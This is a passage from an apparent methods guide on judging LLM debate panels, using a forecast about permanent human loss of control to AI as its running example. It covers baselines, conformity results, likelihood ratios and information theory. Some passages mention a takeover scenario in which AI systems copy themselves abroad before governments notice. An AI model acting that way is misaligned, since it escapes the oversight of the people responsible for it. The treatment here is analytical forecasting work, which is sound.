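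The synthesis also needs a list, taken from the first answers, of what would change each debater's estimate. A might raise its estimate if a leading model could run on ordinary office computers with little loss of ability. C might lower its estimate if an international exercise found and shut down scattered copies within days. If B named nothing, the synthesis should report that too. A reader can then check a year later whether any of these things has happened.

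### Finding what is missing

Every sentence in the sample synthesis is correct, but it omits claim 4, about the treaty. Models are bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested them on medical notes based on transcripts of consultations. Each of 500 pairs contained a sound note and a copy with one error. When the copy contained an added or altered fact, the model judges scored it below the sound note 79 to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50 to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

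Rewording the request and taking votes among judges didn't solve the problem. Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The question "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" gives a model text to examine, which "Is anything missing?" doesn't. Still, the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. Both methods failed on facts that the note repeated elsewhere.

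To check the synthesis for omissions, the organiser gives the transcript to a second model that hasn't seen the synthesis and has it list every claim, condition and reply. The organiser compares this list with the claim table, which may have gaps of its own. The model then looks for each item separately in the synthesis and marks it as present, partly present or absent. To test this check, the organiser can delete a known claim from a few copies of the synthesis and count how often the model marks it as absent.

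A person should still read the transcript, starting with the debater whose final position was furthest from the others. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share the models' weakness at catching omissions.

### Keeping the arguments apart from the winner

The synthesis should list the arguments and state who won in separate parts, preferably written by separate model calls. The call that lists the arguments shouldn't receive the ballots or the judges' votes. Otherwise the model may give more space to the winning side, and any bias in the verdict will spread to the list. This precaution is easy to take, though no experiment described here has tested it.

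The synthesis can then order the arguments by how much they could change the estimate and whether anyone can check them. In the example, claim 2 should come first. Although it came from C, whose estimate was far from the other two, a reader can look for evidence on whether current AI systems can copy themselves to other machines and how quickly anyone would notice. Claim 1 comes next because records of where the largest models run are direct evidence for or against it. A separate paragraph then gives the verdict, the votes, the judges and the assumption that the trillion-dollar disaster has already happened.

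## Comparing the debate with simpler methods

Readers can learn from a good synthesis what the debaters argued, but not whether the debate improved the answer. To test that, the organiser has to ask the same models the same question using simpler methods and compare the results.

*The Cost of Consensus* shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Ten copies of a small Qwen model spent three rounds debating arithmetic problems with awkwardly large numbers, then voted. They were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 25.6% for a single answer from the same model. But ten copies that reconsidered their own answers without seeing each other's scored 61.0% and used less than a third as many tokens as the debate.

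### Three baselines at equal cost

A debate combines several attempts at the question, a chance to reconsider, and replies from the other debaters. Three baselines help to separate the effects of these elements. The single answer has none of them. The vote baseline takes the majority answer of several independent runs, or the median if the answers are probabilities. The reflection baseline, which is also the control in the debate procedure, adds the chance to reconsider. Only the difference between the reflection and debate results can be attributed to the exchange between debaters.

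The baselines should also use as much computation as the debate. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured about 700 tokens for one answer from GPT-4o and about 7,000 for a debate among five copies. A vote using the same number of tokens would therefore have ten members rather than five. For other debates, the number of voters is the debate's total tokens divided by the tokens in one answer.

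The difference in price can be smaller than the difference in total tokens, because companies usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes. In the Qwen experiment, the debate read 15,812 tokens per problem and wrote 2,428, while reflection read 3,060 and wrote 2,336. The debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, but if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, it costs only 1.9 times as much. It is best to publish separate counts of tokens read and written.

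### Why an exchange may add nothing to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate between copies of one model. It represents a debater's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose six of the ten balls stand for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The debater answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer given, including its own.

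Three such debaters can produce four results in the first round.

| Right answers given | Chance | Each debater's belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |

Weighting the last column by the chances gives exactly 60%. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, and these movements cancel on average. A vote on the first answers is right whenever at least two debaters are right, which happens in 21.6% + 43.2% = 64.8% of cases.

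The same holds for any number of debaters. If an urn holds s balls, a share p of them right, and the debater hears n answers from debaters with the same belief, it expects np of those answers to be right. Its expected new belief is

(sp + np) / (s + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its present value.

Comparing 60% with 64.8% is slightly unfair, because the first figure is for one debater and the second is for a whole panel. The organiser can also take a vote after the debate. In this example, a vote after one round would be right 64.6% of the time, marginally less often than a vote before the debate, because the round pulls all the debaters in the same direction.

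Real debaters may not behave as the urn model assumes. If they all adopt the majority's first answer, for example, each debater's accuracy rises from 60% to 64.8%, but the final vote is the same as the first. A rise in individual accuracy is therefore not evidence that the panel's answer has improved.

### What the argument assumes

The 64.8% figure assumes that the three copies make errors independently. If they always gave the same answer, a vote would be right only 60% of the time. Voting also helps only if the debaters are right more than half the time. If each were right 40% of the time, a vote would be right only 35.2% of the time. Nobody knows whether the debaters are right more than half the time on premise 5, so a vote could just as well make a wrong answer more likely.

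The martingale result requires each debater's belief to equal the average belief of all the debaters it hears, including itself. Copies of one language model that all hear one another meet this condition. A debater that hears only itself also meets it, so under the result's assumptions, reflection doesn't help on average either.

When debaters start with different beliefs, individual beliefs can change. If three debaters have ten balls each and beliefs of 80%, 50% and 50%, the first debater's expected belief falls to 75.4% after one round and the others' rise to 52.3%, while the average stays at 60%.

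The most questionable assumption is that debaters count answers and ignore reasons. In the urn model, another debater's answer adds one ball whether that debater found a flaw in the argument or made a lucky guess. If debaters can recognise good reasons, the result doesn't apply.

### When debate should beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from that possibility and reach the opposite conclusion. They suppose that behind each reply lies some interpretation of the question, one of which is correct. A debater reads the replies, works out which interpretation best explains them, and answers accordingly. Their theorem is that the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers, if four main conditions hold:

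- The correct interpretation makes right answers more probable than any other does, and it also fits the question best.
- No debater rules out the correct interpretation from the start.
- Given an interpretation, the debaters' replies are independent of one another.
- At least one first reply fits the correct interpretation better than any other.

One debater can outweigh two others in a debate. Suppose two debaters misread a question and the third reads it correctly, so a vote would favor the misreading two to one. Each wrong reply is twice as likely under the misreading as under the correct reading, but the third reply includes detailed working that is ten times as likely under the correct reading. A debater with no prior preference multiplies these ratios and gets odds of 10 to 4 for the correct reading, or 71%.

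A lone wrong debater can overturn a correct majority by the same arithmetic if its reasoning is more convincing. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that debaters may not be independent if they copy one another or share strong biases. Copies of one model usually share such biases. Nobody can confirm that any first reply to a speculative question was right.

The two theorems don't contradict each other, as Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, point out. Exchange is neutral when the debaters are alike and merely pool their answers, and it corrects errors when one of them has something informative to contribute. Yoa and colleagues therefore let one model answer alone and consult another only when the first model's token probabilities suggest that it is unsure. Under their assumptions, the gain in accuracy is at least

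(share of questions where it is unsure) × (chance that the other model has a right answer) × (improvement from reading it).

With values of 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain would be 3 points. In the experiments, this method was more accurate than both voting and full debate, and used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer. It relies on the model having low confidence in its wrong answers, which may not hold for errors it learned in training.

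### Experiments with all three baselines

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models could make their answers worse when they reconsidered them without outside feedback. This finding is now mainly of historical interest, because reflection has helped in several later experiments.

Hao and colleagues ran one of the most careful of these comparisons. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered the disputed questions again under three conditions, always starting from its own first answer. In the first condition it saw nothing from the other copies, in the second it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

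The copies changed 37% of their answers when they saw nothing from the others, 47% after seeing the others' answers, and 51% after seeing the reasoning too. Most of the instability was therefore there without persuasion, but someone reading only the debate transcripts might attribute all of the 51% to it.

| Method | Right answers, all 4,900 questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75.13% | 700 |
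| Vote of five | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reflection, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Others' answers shown, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Full debate, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Debate and reflection were equally accurate, but debate used 57% more tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so any real advantage for debate in this setting is small. The exchange still had effects: compared with reflection, it changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong.

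On the disputed questions, individual copies were right 42.2% of the time after reflection and 45.9% after debate. Debate made individual copies more accurate without improving their majority vote, much as if they had been following the majority. These results come from one round of debate between copies of one model, and Hao and colleagues did not test a ten-member vote, which would have used as much computation as the debate.

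*The Cost of Consensus* used smaller models, larger panels and harder questions. It also included a filler control, in which the debaters read another problem's reasoning instead of replies to their own.

| Questions and model | Single answer | Debate | Reflection | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
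| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Reflection beat debate in all six rows, and unrelated reasoning beat debate in five. The two Llama gaps between debate and reflection could be due to chance. The software cut each reply to about 140 tokens of reasoning before passing it on, which may also have put debate at a disadvantage. The small models may not have been able to judge what they read, and this experiment can't show whether stronger ones would do better.

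In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a vote of five also did better on average than every form of debate across seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 76.9% and the best debate 73.8%. All of the vote's lead came from the two sets on arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five, the same debate beat the vote on four and tied on one, averaging 70.3% against 69.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote won five of the seven sets, so this pattern may be specific to Qwen. Still, results on mathematics are a poor guide to whether a debate about premise 5 would beat a vote.

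Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which the software locked in any right answer a debater gave. This can't be used in practice because it requires having the right answers in advance, but it raised the average accuracy of five-round debates from 71% to 83%. The debaters were producing many right answers but could not identify which ones to keep.

### The case for debate

Some results favour debate. Hu and colleagues tested several models on six sets of questions, comparing debates among seven copies of a model with votes among seven copies. Debate won 15 of the 22 comparisons, lost 6 and tied 1, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Its largest gain was about 4 points, with Gemini 2.0 Flash on judging which of two replies followed instructions better. Its largest loss was about 8 points, with Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning problems. The debates could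 also use more computation than the votes, because they could run for ten rounds while each vote used only seven answers.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found a more consistent benefit on questions about cultural norms, which are closer to questions of value than mathematics is. Two models exchanged feedback once, and both ended up more accurate than a single model in 19 of 21 settings. But self-reflection worked better for some models and debate for others, so comparing debate only with a single answer overstates how often debate is the better choice.

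Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct defence of debate in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They blame poor results on the debaters' instructions. In their tests, pairs of different models debated whether another model's reply contained a mistake. Debaters prompted to win misread the requirements and overstated their claims, and the pair usually did far worse than the better model alone. When prompted to seek consensus, a strong debater often gave up a correct judgement to agree with a weak one.

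A third set of instructions told the debaters to add missing evidence, accept correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. Software checked that their quotations matched the source. Only this version beat the better single model on average, and Chen and colleagues report that it also beat voting with the same token budget.

Two features of this test limit what it implies for premise 5. First, the debaters had a text to check, while a forecast about permanent loss of control offers little to check. Second, the scoring gave extra weight to finding every mistake. If half the replies contain a mistake, a program that flags every reply without reading it scores 0.83 out of 1. Some of the gain could therefore come from flagging mistakes more readily, though the protocol's instructions are still worth copying.

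Debate may also help when the first answers disagree too much for a vote to be useful. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared single answers, votes of three and two-debater debates, giving each method the same limit of 960 written tokens. Debate was the best method in only one of four combinations of model and question set. But on 74 questions where Llama's three votes all differed, debate was right 35% of the time and the vote 16%. With Ministral, the figures were 25% and 19%.

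The same experiment suggests that holding debates only when a panel's first answers are split would miss many questions on which debate helps. According to the paper's summary, the first vote was unanimous but wrong on 66% of the questions where debate helped. The detailed counts for Llama give a lower figure, 17 of 47, or 36%, and match the 66% only if two-to-one splits are included. By either figure, debate can help when the first answers are unanimous, but on Llama's unanimous questions it corrected 17 answers and spoiled 18.

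Given these experiments, the claim that a debate works better than a vote needs evidence. It can be true, most plausibly when debaters can check one another's claims, but showing that a debate improves on a single answer is not enough to establish it.

### Comparisons without an answer key

On premise 5 the organiser can't measure accuracy, but can still find out which part of the procedure changed the verdict. Suppose three debaters start with a median of 12%, which falls to 7% if they debate and to 8% if they only reflect separately. Four of the five points would then have been lost without any exchange, so the organiser shouldn't report that the debaters persuaded one another to move from 12% to 7%.

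The reflection prompt has to match the debate prompt closely, because small changes in wording can affect how often a model changes its answer. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own answers to a set of graduate-level science questions. It changed 8.8% of them when told to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider this question". The control also has to use the same model as the debate, because the differences between models are even larger. On the main set of questions, counting only those where a model's copies had disagreed, reflection changed 12% of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

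After the baselines, seven tests show what the verdict depends on:

1. Rerun the debate in fresh sessions with nothing changed.
2. Swap the sides, so that the model that argued for recovery now argues for permanent loss of control.
3. Reorder the speakers.
4. Paraphrase the question without changing what would settle it.
5. Change the models.
6. Replace the other debaters' arguments with filler of the same length, but keep their stated answers.
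7. Run the same procedure on forecasts that have since resolved.

The reruns come first because they show how much the verdict varies by chance. If twenty identical debates on premise 5 end anywhere between 4% and 12%, a result of 10% after paraphrasing could be due to chance. The other tests should change one feature at a time and include several runs of each version.

Swapping sides is a useful check only when the prompts assign the sides. If Claude wins both when it argues for recovery and when it argues for permanent loss of control, the verdict reflects the debaters' skill. If recovery wins whichever model defends it, skill is a less likely explanation, though the judge may still be biased toward that conclusion.

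Some changes may make little difference. When Hao and colleagues shuffled the order of the other copies' answers, the share of otherwise steady debaters that adopted one of those answers fell only from 29% to 27%. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered it to 26%. These figures are for GPT-4o on science questions, and they measure conformity rather than the final verdict, so the tests are still needed on any other panel.

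### Replacing the arguments with filler

The filler test separates the effect of an argument from the effect of reading a longer message. For premise 5, one group of debaters would read the real replies. Another would read the same probabilities, but with the arguments replaced by neutral text of equal length, such as a history of electricity grids. If both groups lower their estimates from 12% to 7%, the arguments probably had little effect.

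Arguments can affect a model beyond the effect of added text. Qian compared real objections with neutral filler and found that the objections weakened Qwen3.8-27B's support for its earlier statements, though the model rarely changed its answer.

Hao and colleagues told a model that its earlier answer was right, then showed it a message from another debater proposing a wrong answer. They varied the message, which contained either only the answer, a bare claim that it was correct, generic text that solved nothing, or a plausible but false argument about the question.

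| Message supporting the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopts it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The messages also differed in length. Even so, compared with a bare claim, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to accept a wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. An organiser can't assume that generic text is harmless or that it will affect every debater the same way.

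The last row shows that all three models responded most strongly to a specific argument that was false. So if the real replies on premise 5 move the debaters more than filler does, the content mattered, but it may have misled them.

### Using forecasts that have resolved

Only the last of the seven tests compares verdicts with the truth. In it, the organiser runs the complete procedure, with the same models, prompts, rounds and judge, on questions whose outcomes became known after the models' training ended. Search tools need a date limit, or the debaters may look up the answer. Schneider and Schramm found their small gain for mixed panels in a test of this kind.

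For yes/no verdicts, only the questions on which two methods disagree help show which is more accurate. Suppose debate and a vote agree on 90 of 100 forecasts, and debate is right on seven of the other ten. This is weak evidence that debate is better, because if the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 34% of such tests. The GPT-4o experiment was more informative because it had 214 disagreements, which split evenly into 107 improved and 107 worsened answers.

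Probabilities give more information per question than yes-or-no answers, and the organiser can compare methods by their average Brier scores. The resolved questions used for this comparison should resemble the one being debated. A hundred forecasts of elections and share prices would test the software and the models' general forecasting ability, but few would resemble a question about governments losing control of AI after a disaster.

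### What twenty identical verdicts establish

Suppose the organiser runs the debate on premise 5 twenty times, and every run concludes that governments would regain control. Let r be the repeat rate, the chance that a new run under the same conditions gives this verdict. If the runs are independent, the chance of twenty in a row is r²⁰. The lower end of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of r that makes this chance 2.5%:

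r = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83.

Because all twenty runs agreed, the organiser can be 95% confident that the repeat rate is above 83%. That lower limit would be 48% if five out of five runs had agreed, 69% for ten out of ten, and 93% for fifty out of fifty. If one of the twenty runs had disagreed, the limit would be 75%.

The calculation covers only the conditions that the organiser repeated. If the twenty runs used four wordings five times each, they test chance variation twenty times but wording only four times. If all four wordings led to the same conclusion, and they are treated as a random sample of possible wordings, the lower bound on the rate for a new wording is only 40%.

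A high repeat rate also doesn't show that a conclusion is true, because a panel that shares a false belief will repeat it just as reliably. The figures from Hao and colleagues imply that when all five copies of GPT-4o initially gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in seven. More copies would have made the agreement look stronger without correcting a shared error.

The Cambridge Union simulation had a similar weakness, because the Opposition's unbroken run of early wins came with only one speaking order and one judge.

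### Reading the results together

The organiser can start with the baselines, which take the least work. If the vote, reflection and debate all give nearly the same probability, the organiser can report the vote and keep the debate as a source of arguments. The other tests matter most when the debate's verdict differs from the baselines.

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Debate beats a single answer but not an equal-cost vote | The gain comes from having several attempts |
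| Debate and reflection move the verdict by the same amount | Reconsidering explains most of the change |
| Real arguments and filler have the same effect | The content of the arguments mattered little |
| Reruns agree, but paraphrases differ | The verdict depends on the wording |
| The same model wins on either side | The verdict reflects debating skill or the judge's preference for that model |
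| The last speaker wins on either side | The verdict depends on speaking order |
| The verdict changes with the models | It reflects the panel's training more than the question |
| Debate beats equal-cost baselines on resolved forecasts | The exchange probably helps on questions of that kind |
| The verdict survives the first six tests, but there is no record on resolved forecasts | The verdict is stable, but its accuracy is unknown |

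Premise 5 will usually fall in the last row. An organiser with a good record on forecasts about the next two years would still have to judge how far that record applies to forecasting a permanent loss of control by 2070.

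## How much the result should change a belief

Suppose a debate on premise 5 passes every stability test, and the panel concludes that humanity would lose power permanently. A reader who had put the chance at 20% can now consider both the arguments and the fact that the panel reached this verdict, and the two should affect the reader's belief in different ways.

### Arguments and verdicts

A reader can check an argument without trusting whoever wrote it. Suppose a debater argues that AI systems could copy themselves abroad before any government reacted, and the reader looks into it and finds that such copying is feasible and hard to detect. That finding should raise the reader's estimate of how likely the scenario is, by the same amount as if the idea had come from a novel, because the evidence is what they found and the debate was only where they got the idea to check.

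When the prompts assign sides, a persuasive case is weak evidence by itself, because a debater told to defend permanent loss of control will make the best case it can whether or not the claim is true. If one side's case is much weaker than expected, that is more informative, provided that the debaters are equally able and had the same sources.

A verdict is more like testimony, because anyone who accepts it on the grounds that the panel reached it is relying on the panel's reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, Claus Beisbart thinks people can reasonably trust a computer simulation as they trust their senses or another person's word, on the assumption that everything is working smoothly. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that such trust requires having no reason to doubt the source. Simulated debates give several reasons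 for doubt, including conformity and shared errors, so a panel needs a record of reliability before its verdict can be trusted.

The reader also has to avoid counting the same argument twice. If the argument about copying has already raised their estimate, they shouldn't raise it again because the panel found it convincing.

### What one verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a verdict supports a claim. It is the probability of getting that verdict if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. To update a belief, the reader converts it to odds and multiplies:

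odds afterwards = odds before × P(verdict if true) / P(verdict if false).

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that a panel answers yes 60% of the time when a claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A yes then raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, which is a probability of 0.30/1.30, or about 23%.

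If five independent voices with this record all answer yes, the reader multiplies the odds by 1.2 five times. Five voices that make nearly all the same errors provide much less evidence. In the last row of the table, they count as 1.05 independent voices, which is about as little independence as Batra and colleagues measured in three-debater panels after long debates.

| Answers | Odds multiplied by | Belief afterwards |
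|---|---|---|
| One yes | 1.20 | 23% |
| One no | 0.80 | 17% |
| Five yes, independent | 2.49 | 38% |
| Three yes and two no, independent | 1.11 | 22% |
| Five yes, worth 1.05 voices | 1.21 | 23% |

The last row raises 1.2 to the power of the effective number of voices (1.2^1.05 ≈ 1.21). This method is rough because the effective number comes from a formula for the variance of an average, not for likelihood ratios.

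One simple model shows how rough it is. Suppose that 60% of the time all five debaters copy a single answer, and otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two debaters is then 0.6, which makes the five equivalent to 1.47 voices, and the device gives a likelihood ratio of 1.31. The exact ratio for five yes answers is

(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6⁵) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 1.25.

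The two ratios lead to beliefs of 24.6% and 23.8%, so the device works tolerably well here.

Unanimous agreement can be evidence against a claim if the debaters' answers are more alike when the claim is false. In an extreme case, they answer independently when the claim is true but all copy one answer when it is false. Five yes answers then have a probability of 0.6⁵, or 8%, if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, so the belief should fall from 20% to about 4%.

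### Where the two probabilities come from

The organiser can estimate both probabilities from forecasts that have resolved. Suppose the panel has answered 200 such questions, and the claim turned out true in 40 of them. The panel had answered yes to 24 of the 40 true claims (60%) and 80 of the 160 false ones (50%), which are the rates in the example.

The panel was right on 104 of the 200 questions, or 52%. A panel that always answered no would have been right on 80%, but its verdicts would carry no information because it would give the same answer whether a claim was true or false. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for the likelihood ratio when most claims on a list are false.

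Two hundred questions are also too few to estimate the likelihood ratio precisely. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 1.61, so a single yes from the panel could justify a belief anywhere from 18% to 29%. The interval includes 1, so the panel's yes may not be evidence either way.

The same method works for verdicts that are probabilities. If the panel gives premise 5 a 7% chance, the reader can check the panel's record instead of adopting that figure. The record should show what share of the claims that turned out true the panel had rated below 10%, and the same share for claims that turned out false. If those shares are 5% and 30%, the likelihood ratio is one sixth, and a belief of 20% falls to 4%.

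These calculations assume that the panel's record carries over to premise 5 and that the panel drew on something the reader hadn't already taken into account. If the reader's 20% came from a careful reading of Carlsmith's report, and the debaters read the same report, the verdict partly repeats what the reader knows. The likelihood ratio should then be closer to one than the ratio calculated from the panel's record.

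### Can a closed exchange add information?

In a closed debate, no new document, search result or measurement enters after the start. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argues that such a debate can only lose information about its evidence. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, though it may make the existing information easier to use.

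The theorem uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let E be the evidence supplied to the debaters and Oᵗ their replies in round t. If each round depends on the evidence only through the previous round, the debate forms a chain,

E → O⁰ → O¹ → O² → …,

and the theorem gives I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ).

Shin lists four conditions: the debaters share the same weights, they receive the evidence only once, each round depends only on the one before, and the procedure treats all debaters alike when it combines their answers. Panels of different models don't meet the first condition, but Shin argues that they still lose information, only at a different rate. Shin also applies the argument to a single model that reasons at length without rereading its sources.

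In the accompanying experiments, models judged scientific claims against supplied passages. Software split each response into claims and scored how well the passages supported them. One form of debate kept 88% of the accuracy measured without debate, but its support score fell by 43%. A procedure in which one model went back to the passages in every round kept 98% of the support score. These results are a good reason to let debaters reread their sources. But true claims that the passages don't support don't raise the score, so a falling score shows that the debaters moved away from the sources, though what they said may still be true.

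The bound, too, is about the supplied evidence. Li and colleagues restate it for the true outcome of a forecast when debaters exchange only numbers, but that version needs a further assumption because models also have knowledge from training. A debater might recall a relevant disaster in the second round that nobody mentioned in the first, and the panel's replies could then contain more information about the truth than before. Shin's second condition fails if the full source stays in every prompt.

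The transcript still can't contain more information about premise 5 than the organiser's materials and the models' training contain together, because everything in it comes from the prompts, the sources, the models' weights and chance. Dividing documents among the debaters, as InfoDelphi does, lets them learn from each other but doesn't raise this limit for the panel as a whole.

Reducing the debate to a verdict loses much more information. Shin points out that a vote among K options can carry at most log₂K bits, or one bit for a yes-or-no question. Most verdicts carry far less. In the example with rates of 60% and 50%, a reader who starts at a probability of 20% has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and one answer from the panel removes about 0.005 bits on average.

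### What a limited reasoner can learn by thinking

Mathematics shows that processing can add something useful, since theorems are worth proving even though they all follow from axioms that mathematicians already have. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that the classical theory leaves out something important. It also gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games better than any human from the rules alone, by playing against itself. On the classical account, AlphaZero gained almost no information, because the rules and the learning method both have short descriptions.

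This is because classical information theory assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner would see every consequence of the axioms at once, but people and language models have to work them out.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to a reasoner. Let H_V(Y) be the smallest average error, measured by log loss, that these methods can achieve when predicting Y without help, and H_V(Y | X) the smallest when they can use X. The usable information in X about Y is

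I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Their main example is an intercepted coded message. A reader with unlimited computation could learn as much about the enemy's plans from the coded message as from the plain text. A reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it, so decoding the message increases the information that reader can use. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, reconciles this with the data processing inequality by noting that processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

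A debate can fully justify a change of belief without adding new evidence about the world. For example, someone who can't work out whether 8,051 is prime might put the chance at 50%, even though the answer is already fixed. If a debater points out that 83 × 97 = 8,051, that person can do the multiplication and be certain that the number isn't prime.

A closed exchange can teach a limited reader something, and Shin's argument doesn't show otherwise. But the successful examples all include a way to tell whether the processing was done correctly. Anyone can check the product of 83 and 97 by multiplying them. The rules of a game determine who won, so AlphaZero had a correct result to learn from after every game. Decoding with the wrong key usually produces gibberish. AI systems now write mathematical proofs that software can check line by line, and a reader can accept such a proof without any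 record of the system's reliability.

Speculative questions mostly lack a procedure for checking whether each step of an argument is valid. A debater might argue that a trillion-dollar disaster would frighten governments, that they would then cooperate, and that cooperation would let them regain control. Further rounds may expose a weak step or add more plausible steps that are just as uncertain, and the debaters can't reliably tell which has happened.

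Readers can still check parts of the argument. A debate may show that someone's probabilities for the premises don't multiply to their probability for the conclusion, or that two of their claims contradict each other. A reader who corrects such an inconsistency has learned something from the debate, even if no debater knew anything new about AI.

### Simulations and thought experiments as arguments

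Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question about computer simulations. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, distinguish two ways of learning about the world. In discovery, people observe the world, as Robert Millikan did when he measured the charge of the electron with suspended oil drops. In inference, they draw conclusions from what they already know. The results of an inference can be new to the person who draws it, but any knowledge of the world in them has to come from its assumptions.

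Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to calculate a result, are a hard case because nobody knows the outcome until they run one. Beisbart and Norton give the example of estimating π/4, about 0.7854, from the average of √(1 − x²) at random points between 0 and 1. Two runs with 100 points gave 0.816 and 0.773, and two with 10,000 points gave 0.785 and 0.787. The random numbers were a means of calculating a value that the formula had already fixed, so nobody learned anything about the world from them.

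Simulated debates also use random numbers, to choose each token. On this view, a debate is an elaborate argument whose assumptions come from the prompt, the documents and the models' training. Averaging a thousand debates removes most of the chance variation, as it does in a Monte Carlo estimate of π/4. But the average approaches whatever these models tend to conclude, which may be wrong, while the Monte Carlo estimate provably approaches the right value.

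Some philosophers hold that simulations literally are experiments, while others think the label matters little, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wendy Parker, who is in the second group, argues that a simulation can be more reliable than an experiment when the background knowledge is good enough. For example, a simulation based on the laws of motion represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. No theory of how governments would respond to power-seeking AI is nearly as well supported as those laws.

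Parker also proposes asking whether a simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false. For a debate, this means estimating the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If the panel would probably have predicted recovery whether or not governments could regain control, its prediction is weak evidence.

A debate can count as an experiment on the language models themselves, because it shows how they respond. Treating it as an observation of governments is a mistake, and realistic dialogue makes that mistake easier to make. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulations that use language models, warns that believable dialogue doesn't show that a model reproduces how people make decisions.

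Thought experiments raise the same issue. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton argues that they are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, and he supports this with pairs that reach opposite conclusions. In one pair, the first thought experiment starts with a working helicopter. If engineers double the size of its rotor and halve the speed, the lift stays the same, so repeating this forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces lift. The second starts with a rotor that doesn't turn. It produces no lift at any size, so doubling its size forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that produces no lift.

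At least one of the two arguments must contain a false premise or a bad step. The step to infinity is the most likely error, because what holds for every rotor in a series need not hold for its limit. When two simulated debates on premise 5 reach opposite verdicts, the organiser must likewise find the faulty premise or step, and a majority vote over more debates wouldn't identify it.

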